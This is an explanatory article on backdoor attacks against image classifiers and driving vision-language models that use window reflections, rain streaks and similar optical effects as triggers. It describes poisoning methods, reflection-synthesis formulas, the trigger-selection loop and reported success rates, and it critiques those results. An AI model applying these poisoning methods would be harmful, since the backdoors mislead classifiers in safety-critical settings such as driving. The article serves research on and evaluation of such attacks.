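# Reflections, shadows and weather effects as image backdoor triggers

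## What is a backdoor triggered by a reflection, a shadow or the weather?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the network learns during this training. When a particular visual signal, the trigger, appears in a picture, the network assigns that picture to the target class, which an attacker chose in advance. On other pictures, the network works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means placing altered examples in the training data.

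The best-known triggers are small added objects, such as a sticker on a road sign. Since 2020 researchers have also made triggers out of ordinary optical effects, such as reflections in window panes, cast shadows, rain, fog and changes in the light. A reflection in a training photograph is less likely to look suspicious than a sticker because reflections are common in photographs, but their being common also causes problems for the attacker. Nearly all the evidence on these triggers comes from laboratory attacks on small classifiers.

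### One backdoor from start to finish

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a system that finds traffic signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its training data held 8,612 images of US signs. The researchers copied images of stop signs and pasted a yellow square, scaled to about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of each sign. They changed the label of these copies from "stop" to "speed limit" and added them to the training data. They did not change the network's design.

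The network then went through ordinary training, which penalises every answer that disagrees with a label, even when the label is false. The training images included many plain stop signs labelled "stop", and nearly identical signs labelled "speed limit" that had a yellow square on them. Only the square separated the two groups, so the network could fit both only by responding to it. Gu and colleagues later found groups of neurons in one of the network's deeper layers that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

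On ordinary test images, the poisoned network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for the same network trained on clean data, so a customer who checked only the average would have accepted it. Checking each type of sign might have raised a doubt, since accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A gain on warning signs hid most of this loss in the average. When the researchers pasted the yellow square onto test images of stop signs, the network classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

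The attacker in this example trains the model and hands it over, but an attacker with less access can also plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who can only add images to the training set and cannot see the model or the rest of the data. With about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of around 600,000, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

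### Labels, rates and scores

Gu and colleagues carried out a dirty-label attack, meaning they altered images of other classes and relabelled them as the target class. Anyone who opens the files can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong, even without noticing the yellow square. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by altering only images that already belong to the target class and keeping their correct labels. To make a network output "speed limit" on demand, the attacker would put the trigger on pictures of real speed-limit signs.

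Clean labels make it harder to train the network to respond to the trigger. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain why in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. Only the trigger can account for a false label, whereas the network can learn to recognise a correctly labelled speed-limit sign from the sign itself, so the trigger adds little. The attacker has to poison enough of the class for the trigger alone to produce that label, but not so much that the network depends on the trigger and fails on ordinary members of the class. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened quickly when they poisoned less than 20% of the target class.

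That 20% is a share of one class, though such figures are often misread as shares of the whole training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard poisoning rate as the number of altered images divided by the number of all training images. Multiplying a class share by the fraction of the data that the class makes up gives this rate. For example, if 150 of 1,000 training images show speed-limit signs, an attacker who alters 20% of those changes 30 images, or 3% of the set. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced window reflections as triggers, poisoned 20% of one class in a set of 4,772 German traffic-sign images. That was about 150 images, or 3.16% of the set. In the paper's set of celebrity faces, where each of 60 people was a class, the same 20% was about 30 images, or 0.57% of the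 data.

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a specialist review of what makes triggers effective, mixes the two figures in a single column of poisoning rates. It lists the stripes of Barni and colleagues at 0.2 to 0.4, which are shares of one class, and the reflections of Liu and colleagues at 0.005 to 0.03, which are shares of the whole set. Barni and colleagues altered roughly 200 of 16,000 traffic-sign images, about 1.25%, which is a smaller share than the reflection attack used on the same kind of sign. But a reader comparing the rates in the column would conclude that the stripes needed at least six times as much poison.

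Two scores describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. If $f$ is the model, $x$ a test image with true label $y$, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ the target class, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x))=t].$$

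An attacker wants both scores to be high. The second depends a good deal on which images are counted. It should exclude images that already belong to the target class, because even a model with no backdoor would assign them to that class. In a test with 13 equally large classes, these images alone would contribute about 8 points. Barni and colleagues excluded them, but averaged their traffic-sign figures over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, so the figures are higher than an average over all classes would be.

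### Why an adversarial example is something else

Most published work on attacks that use shadows, raindrops or natural light is about adversarial examples, not backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at test time to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with. For instance, *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) simulates snow on traffic signs, varying the amount and covering key regions until the classifier, which has no backdoor, errs.

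In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. An adversarial attacker needs to control only the test input, but has to search for a weakness the model already has. A backdoor attacker chooses a signal, then makes the model respond to it. Chen and colleagues give the example of spectacles used to fool face recognition. Earlier researchers had to compute a new printed pattern for each wearer, but a backdoor can use ordinary spectacles from a shop, and they work for anyone who knows which pair to wear.

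A shadow backdoor requires the classifier to learn a shadow as a signal for one chosen answer. Successful attacks with adversarial shadows don't show that this is possible, because they show only that shadows can confuse a classifier.

The distinction also matters when reading the results of backdoor experiments, because a trigger can cause errors without any backdoor. In a variant of their attack that aimed for any wrong answer, Gu and colleagues also tested the yellow square on an unpoisoned network. The square alone lowered that network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor clearly had an effect. The difference between the two networks could be much smaller when the trigger covers the whole picture. Liu and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a black bear, with a natural reflection across it, that an ordinary classifier labelled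 a rocking chair with 82% confidence. A fair test of a reflection or fog backdoor therefore also runs an unpoisoned model on the same triggered pictures and counts how often it gives the target class.

### From patches to reflections, 2017 to 2020

The yellow square was a fixed patch, identical in pattern and position on every poisoned sign. In the same year Chen and colleagues spread the trigger over the entire picture by mixing a second image $k$ into the photograph $x$, pixel by pixel, as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. With a small $\alpha$ the second image, in one case a Hello Kitty cartoon, was hard to see. Both attacks relied on false labels. In 2019 Barni and colleagues kept the labels correct and used faint vertical stripes as the trigger, adding $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$ to the brightness of column $j$ in an image $m$ columns wide. With six cycles across a traffic sign, they judged the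 stripes almost invisible. All of these patterns were artificial, so a reviewer who spotted one would have no innocent explanation for it. In 2020 Liu and colleagues instead used a faint second image that cameras record every day, the reflection in a pane of glass.

### What a natural effect gains the attacker, and what it costs

An obvious advantage of these triggers is that they look plausible. In a clean-label attack with reflections, a reviewer sees a correctly labelled sign with an ordinary blemish. Natural effects also vary between scenes, so the attacker can use many different reflections or shadows, whereas a patch attack repeats one pattern, and both people and automatic filters can detect the repetition.

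A shadow or a rain shower would also leave no evidence for the attacker to remove. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of using objects as triggers on real roads. A sticker or traffic cone affects every vehicle that passes, not just the intended one, and someone has to come back to remove it, at the risk of being seen.

It is hard to produce these effects on demand in the real world. Chen and colleagues conceded that altering a whole image may not be feasible in a real attack, especially at test time, so they turned to spectacles. Yuan and colleagues, comparing attacks on driving systems, class the reflection attack as digital and infeasible for real-world deployment. They were promoting a rival attack that uses ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so their judgement is not neutral, but the difficulty is real. An attacker who edits image files can also strengthen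 the trigger at test time, which nobody can do with real fog. When Barni and colleagues made their stripes stronger in the test images than in the training images, the success rate on traffic signs rose from 26–73%, depending on the target class, to 78–93%.

A natural effect can also appear in an image without the attacker adding it. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was always dark in the clean images, so the backdoor could never go off by accident. Everyday objects are harder to control. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public image collections for possible triggers and found that things like jeans already appear there beside many other objects. An attacker who uses rain cannot rule out accidents either, since any rainy photograph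 could set off the backdoor and reveal it to the model's owner. Correctly labelled rainy photographs from all classes in the training data probably also weaken the link that the attacker is trying to create. Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, set off the backdoor, and held that the figure should be 0%. The equivalent measure for a reflection backdoor is how often a reflection other than the attacker's sets it off.

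### Three tests for a natural trigger

A natural effect must meet three conditions to work as a trigger. An attacker must be able to synthesize it, since few will photograph hundreds of signs in the right weather. The altered images must get past the people and programs that check the training data. The backdoor must also activate on real photographs. The yellow square easily meets the first condition but fails the second because its images have false labels. The evidence that it meets the third is limited to a test with one Post-it note.

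Most experiments with reflections, shadows and weather use synthetic composites, images to which a program added the effect after the camera took the picture. Wenger and colleagues would call such a trigger digital, however natural it looks, because the attacker still has to edit the image between the camera and the classifier. In a physical test, the glass, shadow or rain was in front of the lens when the camera took the picture. The two kinds of test can differ widely. If the same program draws the fog in the training and test images, a high attack success rate may show only that the network has learned to recognise that program's fog.

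## How is a window reflection made into a trigger, and how well does it work?

A camera pointed through a window records mostly light from the scene beyond the glass, along with some light reflected off the glass from objects on the photographer's side. The two add up on the sensor, so a program can imitate a reflection by adding a faint second picture to a photograph. Liu and colleagues used this method in their 2020 attack, Refool. The attacker computes reflections, picks those that work best as triggers and adds them to correctly labelled images of the target class.

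### Three kinds of computed reflection

Let $x$ be the clean photograph, $x_R$ the picture that will appear as a reflection, and $x_{adv}$ the result. The model is

$$x_{adv} = x + x_R \otimes k.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of $x_R$ with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. The kernel $k$ is the grid of weights, which controls how bright and blurred the reflection looks. Liu and colleagues use a different kernel for each of three situations.

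If the scene and the reflected object are both in focus, the reflection is sharp. The kernel is then a single number $\alpha$, which the program picks at random between 0.05 and 0.4. The program adds that fraction of the second picture's brightness to the first.

A reflection is blurred if the camera focuses on the scene and the reflected object is at another distance. In this case, the kernel's weights fall off smoothly with the distance $d$ from its centre, as $\exp(-d^2/(2\sigma)^2)$, with $\sigma$ between 1 and 5. A larger $\sigma$ gives more blur. The program must also scale the weights down to a small total, or the reflection would hide too much of the photograph.

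Thick or double glazing reflects light from more than one surface, so the reflection appears twice, slightly offset, an effect known as ghosting. The kernel for this effect has two spikes separated by a shift $\delta$ of 3 to 8 pixels, with $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.35. The shift is between 1% and 4% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide traffic-sign image.

### One pixel by hand

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pixel on a grey sign has brightness 0.50, and the reflected picture has a bright pixel of 0.80 in the same place. A sharp reflection with $\alpha = 0.3$ gives

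$$0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.74.$$

In a blurred reflection, the result also depends on the neighbouring pixels. A simple example is a kernel of three weights in a row, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.06, which also add up to 0.3. If the pixels on either side of the bright one are dark, at 0.20 each, the reflection adds $0.06 \times 0.20 + 0.18 \times 0.80 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.168$, and the sign's pixel rises only to about 0.67. If the neighbours are also at 0.80, it rises to 0.74, as in the sharp case. Blur therefore removes small details from a reflection but leaves large shapes mostly intact. For a ghost whose two copies have strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, the program adds $0.2 \times 0.80$ from one copy and, from the other, 0.1 times the brightness of a pixel a few places away. If that pixel is at 0.40, the result is $0.50 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.70$.

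The sum can exceed 1, the largest value an ordinary image file can store, so the program has to clip it to 1. For a sharp reflection, this happens wherever $\alpha x_R > 1 - x$. On a white part of the sign, where $x$ is 0.90, the reflection above would give 1.14, and a dimmer reflected pixel of 0.40 would give 1.02. Both become 1, so the reflection's shape disappears there. Even at the maximum $\alpha$ of 0.4, clipping can affect only pixels where $x$ is above 0.6. Computed reflections therefore show up best on dark surfaces and may vanish on white ones.

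By contrast, the blending formula of Chen and colleagues gives $0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.59$ with the same numbers. Its result can never exceed 1, because it dims the photograph when adding the second image. The reflection formula keeps the photograph at full brightness, which is closer to what a window does, though real glass also blocks some of the light from the scene.

### Choosing 200 reflections out of 5,000

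Liu and colleagues took their candidate reflections from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs. Not all of these make good triggers. A small object may leave too little for the network to learn, and a very strong reflection is easier for a person to notice. To find the most effective pictures, the researchers kept a score for each of 5,000 candidates, starting at 1, and repeated four steps:

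1. Take the 200 candidates with the highest scores. In the first round all the scores are equal, so the choice is random.
2. Add each of the 200 to one training image, using one of the three kernels.
3. Train a trial network on the poisoned data.
4. Add each reflection to validation images from classes other than the target, and count how many of them the trial network assigns to the target class. This count is the reflection's new score.

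If $t$ is the target class and $f$ the trial network, the score of reflection $i$ is

$$W_i = \sum_{x \in D_{val}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x + x_R^i \otimes k) = t\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the network gives the target class and 0 otherwise.

Candidates not used in a round receive the median score, which is meant to give them a better chance of entering the next one. This is presumably the median of the 200 new scores, so about half of the 200 would keep their places and other candidates would replace the rest. If it were the median of the whole list, it would equal 1 after the first round, because 4,800 entries would still have that score, and any reflection that had fooled the trial network twice would stay ahead of every untried one. Trying all 5,000 candidates even once takes at least 25 rounds, and each round requires training a network.

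The attacker does not need the victim's data to select the reflections. Liu and colleagues report that reflections selected using one dataset also worked on unrelated datasets without further adjustment. This is probably because the reflections don't depend on the weaknesses of a particular network. The victim's network learns to associate them with the target class from the poisoned images, so they only have to be easy to detect against many backgrounds. A large, high-contrast shape is easy to detect on both a face and a road sign.

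A reflection could score well without having become a trigger. It might push pictures towards the target class even in an unpoisoned network, for example because it contains a round shape and the target is a round sign. Subtracting the number of target-class answers that an unpoisoned network gives for the same pictures would remove this effect from the score.

### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class in each dataset, or between 0.57% and 3.27% of the whole training set. For each poisoned image, they picked one of the 200 reflections and one of the three kernels at random. They made the triggered test images the same way, adding reflections from the same 200 to test photographs, so these images were all synthetic composites.

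The table compares the attack's success rates (%) with those of three rival attacks that the researchers also ran. "Patch" is the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues. "Noise and patch" is an earlier clean-label attack that adds both adversarial noise and a patch to the target-class images. "Stripes" is the attack of Barni and colleagues. The victim model was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, in every row except the last, which used a DenseNet-121.

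| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Patch | Noise and patch | Stripes | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 13 | 4,772 | 24.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 91.7 |
| Belgian signs (BelgiumTSC) | 11 | 3,556 | 11.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 85.7 |
| Chinese signs (CTSRD) | 22 | 2,028 | 25.2 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 91.7 |
| Celebrity faces (PubFig) | 60 | 5,181 | 42.9 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 81.3 |
| Objects (part of ImageNet) | 12 | 12,406 | 15.8 | 55.4 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
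| Objects, DenseNet-121 | 12 | 12,406 | 20.1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 |

Reflections did best on every dataset, though they beat the noise-and-patch attack by less than 3 points on faces. These rates are averages over sharp, blurred and double reflections, because the program mixed the three kinds.

In the main experiments the attack did little harm to clean accuracy, which fell from 87.4% to 86.3% on German signs and from 99.9% to 99.5% on Belgian signs. The losses were larger in the paper's supplementary tests of four other target classes on the German signs, where clean accuracy dropped to between 81.3% and 85.8% while the success rate stayed between 88% and 92%. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the largest of these losses, about 6 points.

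The datasets were also small. The full German set has 43 classes and 39,209 training images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an unpoisoned network on it to 98% accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences. Liu and colleagues used about an eighth as many images, and their unpoisoned network reached only 87% on 13 classes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are correctly labelled, so a network can learn the label from the sign instead of the trigger. A network that learns the signs poorly may rely more on the trigger, so the attack may be weaker against a better-trained one.

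### What counted as a success

The paper defines the success rate in the usual way, counting only answers in the target class. In the instructions that Liu and colleagues published with their code, however, the success rate is $1 - r$, where $r$ is the network's accuracy on reflected images, so any wrong answer counts. For example, if the attacker wanted "speed limit" and the network called a reflected stop sign a "no entry" sign, the attack would count as a success under the instructions but not under the paper's definition.

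The sample results in the instructions show how much this could matter. With class 0 of the German signs as the target, the network correctly classified 84.7% of ordinary images of class 1 and 11.0% of reflected ones. The success rate by the $1-r$ rule is 89.0%, but the network already got 15.3% of the ordinary images wrong. For class 2, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 2.2%. Drops this large show that the reflections strongly affected the poisoned network. But the instructions don't report how many of the errors were the target class, or how many errors the same reflections cause in an unpoisoned network. Wu and colleagues' benchmark separately reports the share of triggered images classified as the target class and the share still classified correctly, which can add up to well under 100%.

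If the published success rates of 75% to 92% came from the $1-r$ rule, they are upper limits on the true rates. A later rerun makes a large overestimate less likely. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), a paper about a defence, used the published Refool code to attack a different network trained on German traffic signs. The attack's success rate, defined to count only answers in the target class, was 95.2%.

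The rerun lists an injection rate of 8% without specifying whether this is a share of the whole dataset or of the target class. The target class is more likely, because an attack that keeps labels correct alters only images from that class, and an average class makes up just 7.7% of a 13-class dataset and 2.3% of a 43-class one. The rate could still be a share of the whole dataset if the target class was unusually large or the rerun also relabelled images from other classes.

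Results also vary between runs. Liu and colleagues warn in their instructions that results change with the network's random starting point and the training method, and they leave this instability for future work. Wu and colleagues note that the results of backdoor attacks in general often vary widely when researchers repeat an attack with a new random choice of images to poison. Differences of 2 or 3 points between attacks, like the one on celebrity faces, therefore mean little.

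### Which reflections set off the backdoor?

The experiments tested only reflections from the 200 that the selection loop had kept because they fooled a poisoned network. The success rates therefore don't show how often an ordinary window reflection would make the network give the attacker's answer. The other 4,800 candidates, which these tests left out, are closer to what a camera captures by chance.

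The network can't simply have memorised the 200 reflection pictures, though, because many of them never appeared in training. The German signs had only about 150 poisoned images, each with one reflection drawn at random, which on average leaves 94 of the 200 unused. The celebrity faces had about 30 poisoned images, which leaves roughly 172 unused. If the test program drew evenly from all 200, about 86% of the reflected test faces carried a reflection that wasn't in the training data, yet the success rate was 81%. Even if every reflection used in training worked, more than three quarters of the new ones must have worked too.

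This calculation assumes that the paper describes the procedure accurately and that successes were answers in the target class, not just any errors. A reflection might cause many errors on its own when the network has to tell 60 similar faces apart. If both assumptions hold, the network learned something more general than a list of pictures, perhaps to detect a second set of outlines over the face.

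If the network learned a general rule of that kind, the attacker would not have to arrange a particular reflection, but the backdoor would also be more likely to activate by accident. Testing the poisoned network with reflections from the 4,800 rejected candidates would show how general the rule is, provided that an unpoisoned network were tested on the same images for comparison.

### The weak patch attack

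The patch attack succeeded only 11% to 43% of the time in these experiments, which is low compared with other results. Gu and colleagues reached 90% with the yellow square. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, the researchers altered and relabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels then succeeded 100% of the time.

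The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues ran the patch attack without changing any labels. In their note to the results, they say they poisoned 20% of the images in the target class, and they make no exception for the patch. In the supplement, they describe the setup for the noise-and-patch attack and the stripes, but not for the patch attack. Elsewhere in the paper they describe BadNets as relying on false labels. Wu and colleagues also classify it that way, and they place Refool among the attacks that keep labels correct. So a plain patch with correct labels ought to do badly. A low poisoning rate could also explain part of the gap, but the relabelled images of Chen and colleagues worked at a far lower rate.

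So the table shows at most that reflections beat a patch when neither attack may change the labels, not that reflections are stronger triggers in general. The other two attacks make a fairer comparison because they were designed to work with correct labels, but even their ranking against reflections may depend on the setting. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, both succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for reflections on German traffic signs. The datasets differ, so this does not reverse the ranking, but it shows that the two attacks can do much better than the 46% to 79% they achieved in the 2020 experiments.

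### Reflections against driving models

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Refool, applied the method to vision-language models. These models take pictures and a question and write an answer. The researchers used DriveLM, a dataset in which each sample has six pictures from cameras around a car, with questions and answers about the traffic. They poisoned 10% of the training data by adding a reflection to the front camera's picture, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Each reflection showed a car, a bus, a bicycle, a motorbike, a bird or a person.

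The attack aimed to slow the model down rather than make it answer incorrectly. In each poisoned sample, the researchers put irrelevant text before the correct answer. The text was either a promise to tell a funny story first or a notice that the model was outdated and needed an update. The attack succeeded if the model produced the extra text when shown the reflection. Because this method changes the training answers, it loses the main advantage of the 2020 attack, which kept the correct labels.

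The team fine-tuned two fairly small models on the poisoned data, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and LLaMA-Adapter with 7 billion. These were the success rates (%):

| Reflected object | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, update notice | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, update notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.48 | 45.79 | 24.04 | 21.65 |
| Bus | 0.03 | 19.49 | 13.37 | 28.91 |
| Bicycle | 21.53 | 38.51 | 24.04 | 42.91 |
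| Motorbike | 5.75 | 12.28 | 28.05 | 41.94 |
| Bird | 0.10 | 43.11 | 14.03 | 32.00 |
| Person | 0.00 | 35.66 | 22.58 | 35.75 |

(In their discussion, Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the two bicycle figures for the update notice to the wrong models.)

The attack always worked less than half of the time. The added text affected the success rate more than the reflected object did. The update notice worked better than the story in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and for Qwen2-VL the average success rate was 32% with the notice and 5% with the story. A short fixed notice may be easier to learn. But the paper's example notice is only about ten words long, so the text that worked best would delay an answer least.

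The researchers measured delay by counting words. With the motorbike reflection and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's answers grew from an average of 176.7 words to 228.8, an increase of about 30%. The backdoor fired on only 28% of these inputs, so if the other answers stayed the same length, those in which it fired must have been about 186 words longer on average. The delay matters only if the driving system waits for the full written answer before braking or steering, and the experiments did not involve a vehicle.

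Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that answers stayed correct apart from the extra text. Their figures support this for LLaMA-Adapter, whose overall quality score stayed at about 57 out of 100 in every setting, but not for Qwen2-VL. In the three settings where Qwen2-VL's backdoor fired most often, a ChatGPT-based grader scored its answers between 25 and 46 out of 100, lower than in any of the other nine. Answers that bad would give an owner reason to suspect the model.

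#### How much poison the driving attack needs

In follow-up tests on LLaMA-Adapter, the success rate rose steeply with the poisoning rate. With a bicycle as the reflection, it was 2.9% when the researchers poisoned 5% of the training data, 62.7% at 15% and 70.9% at 20%. With a car, it rose from 0.7% at the lowest rate to 61.2% at the highest. The results table gives identical figures for the story and the update notice at 5%, 15% and 20%, but not at 10%. One set of results seems to have been copied into both columns, so it is unclear which text the figures belong to. The trend is probably sound, since it appears for both objects.

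The 2020 attack reached a success rate of 75% or more while altering far less of the training set, at most 3.27%. It also kept the correct labels, which normally makes a backdoor harder to plant. Several differences could explain the gap. The driving model receives six pictures, only one of them from the front camera, so most of its input is unchanged. It also has to write text, whereas a classifier picks one of a few dozen classes at most. Finally, the 2025 team chose its reflections at random within each kind of object, whereas the Refool researchers used only those that had passed their selection. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

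#### Other cameras and other reflections

An attacker can't always control which camera catches a reflection, so Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the backdoor on one camera's pictures and tested it on another's. A model trained on front-camera reflections produced the extra text 43.1% of the time when the reflection appeared in the front picture and 37.3% of the time when it appeared in the back picture. When they trained on the back camera and tested on the front, the rate was very low. They suggest that the model relies more on the front view, where most of the important objects appear.

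The 43.11% for the front camera also appears in the main results for Qwen2-VL with the bird and the update notice, although the camera tests used LLaMA-Adapter. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison between front and back uses this figure as its baseline, so it needs some caution.

The 2020 study left open whether reflections outside the attacker's chosen set also fire the backdoor, and the tests across objects suggest that some do. A model trained on bicycle reflections responded strongly to motorbike reflections, and vice versa. Less similar objects worked less well, though the rate often stayed above zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned to respond to any unusual reflection, which agrees with the calculation for the celebrity faces above. A passing motorbike reflected in a shop window or the car's own windscreen might therefore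 set off a backdoor built around bicycles.

#### A graffiti trigger for comparison

Driving models are not hard to backdoor in general. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti with a question in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. An image generator painted the graffiti onto walls in the training pictures. The model was supposed to misbehave only when both the graffiti and the language switch were present. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and did not activate on inputs without the trigger. On the larger of the two models tested, the success rate averaged 90% across poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

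This is much stronger than the reflection attack at the same rate, but the two studies used different models and payloads. The change of language is also a very clear signal in a system trained mainly on English questions, and it may account for most of the effect. The comparison suggests that a faint reflection in one of six pictures is a weak signal for such a model, but it does not show that graffiti alone would do better.

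### Reuse of the 2020 method

Other researchers have mostly used Refool as a ready-made trigger. Wu and colleagues included it among the 20 attacks in their benchmark. *BadRefSR* (2025) applies it to a different task, sharpening a low-resolution picture with the help of a second, sharper reference picture. The attacker puts the trigger on the reference picture. A reflection is one of six triggers in the study, along with patches, colour shifts and slight distortions, and the reflections are again computed. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) includes an overview of earlier backdoor attacks, in which the real-life implementation entry for Refool is blank.

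## How are rain, fog and cast shadows made into triggers?

A reflection adds a second picture to a photograph. Rain, fog and shadows change the photograph in other ways, so each needs its own image model. Only a few studies have trained backdoors that use rain or snow as the trigger. Fog and shadows have so far appeared almost entirely in adversarial examples, which fool models that have no backdoor.

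### Raindrops on the lens

A raindrop on the lens or windscreen is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears in the photograph as a soft round patch that blurs the scene behind it. Falling drops move while the shutter is open, so they appear as thin bright streaks.

A simple program for lens drops makes a blurred copy of the photograph and shows the copy only where the drops are:

$$I = (1-m)\,x + m\,(x \otimes k).$$

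Here $x$ is the clean photograph and $k$ is a blur kernel whose weights add up to 1. The mask $m$ is 1 inside a drop, 0 outside it and between 0 and 1 at the rim. Suppose a black stroke of brightness 0.20 crosses a white sign of brightness 0.90, and the kernel averages nine pixels, three of them on the stroke. The blurred value is $(3 \times 0.20 + 6 \times 0.90)/9 \approx 0.67$, so the stroke fades most of the way to white in the middle of the drop. At the rim, where $m = 0.5$, its brightness rises only to 0.43.

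Most attacks that use raindrops on the lens target ordinary models at test time. *AdvRain* simulates a lens sticker with fake raindrops on it and searches for the drop positions that do the most harm. With 20 drops, it reduced the average accuracy of two unpoisoned classifiers by more than 40%. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) simulates snow and hail on the lens as well as rain. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to generate the drops. Training a classifier on the resulting images made it more robust to real raindrops. Including such images in the training data would also counteract a raindrop backdoor.

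Zhao and colleagues (2022, *Security and Communication Networks*) proposed raindrops as a backdoor trigger for image classifiers. Twenty well-placed drops cause many errors even in an unpoisoned network, so a test of this backdoor needs one as a control.

### A backdoor trained on rain streaks

The most detailed results for rain in the air come from models that count people. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that turn a photograph into a density map, a grid of numbers whose sum is the estimated crowd size. These models have no classes, so the attacker chooses a ratio instead of a target class. With a ratio of 0.2, the model should report a fifth of the true number of people whenever the trigger is present.

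The researchers took one picture of rain, $y$, resized it to fit each photograph $x$, and blended the two:

$$x' = 0.7\,x + 0.3\,y.$$

A rain picture can be blended into a photo with the formula Chen and colleagues used in 2017, here with a weight of 0.7 on the photo and 0.3 on the rain. If the rain picture is black between its white streaks, a road pixel of brightness 0.40 becomes $0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58$ under a streak and 0.28 between streaks. Real streaks mostly brighten the pixels they cross and leave the others unchanged, but this formula also darkens the rest of the picture by 30%, so a network could learn to respond to the dimness instead of the streaks.

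The attack also used false annotations. For a target ratio of 0.2, Sun and colleagues randomly deleted about four fifths of the marked heads in each poisoned photograph. The table shows the predicted count divided by the true count, averaged over test photographs of Shanghai streets. A value of 1 is correct, and the attacker wants 0.2 on rainy images. One of the two middle columns shows results after adding rain to 10% of the whole training set but keeping the true counts. The other shows results on ordinary images after poisoning 10% of the set with false counts.

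| Counting model | No poisoning, rainy test images | Rain with true counts, rainy test images | Rain with false counts, ordinary test images | Rain with false counts, rainy test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| CAN | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| SFANet | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| KDMG | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.29 |

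(The formula printed for the rainy images also divides by the attacker's ratio, but the published values only make sense without that step.)

The backdoor worked on four of the five models. The exception was SFANet, at 0.59, but it reached 0.44 with only 5% of the data poisoned, so variation between runs probably explains part of its result. Unlike the reflection experiments, the study also tested the trigger on unpoisoned models as a control. Rain alone shifted their counts by up to 25% in either direction, which is far too little to explain a drop to a quarter of the true number.

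When the rainy training images kept their true counts, no backdoor formed, and most of the errors that rain had caused disappeared. This supports the suspicion that correctly labelled bad-weather images in a training set hinder the attack. A clean-label rain attack on a classifier might still work, because the rain would appear on only one class. The closest equivalent for a counting model would be to add rain only to photographs with few people.

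The attack could also raise the count. With 10% of the data poisoned and a target ratio of 2, the five models' counts were between 1.75 and 1.92 times the true number on rainy images. The method also worked on vehicles, though less well. On a set of traffic photographs, CSRNet's count fell to 0.39 of the true number when the attacker wanted 0.2.

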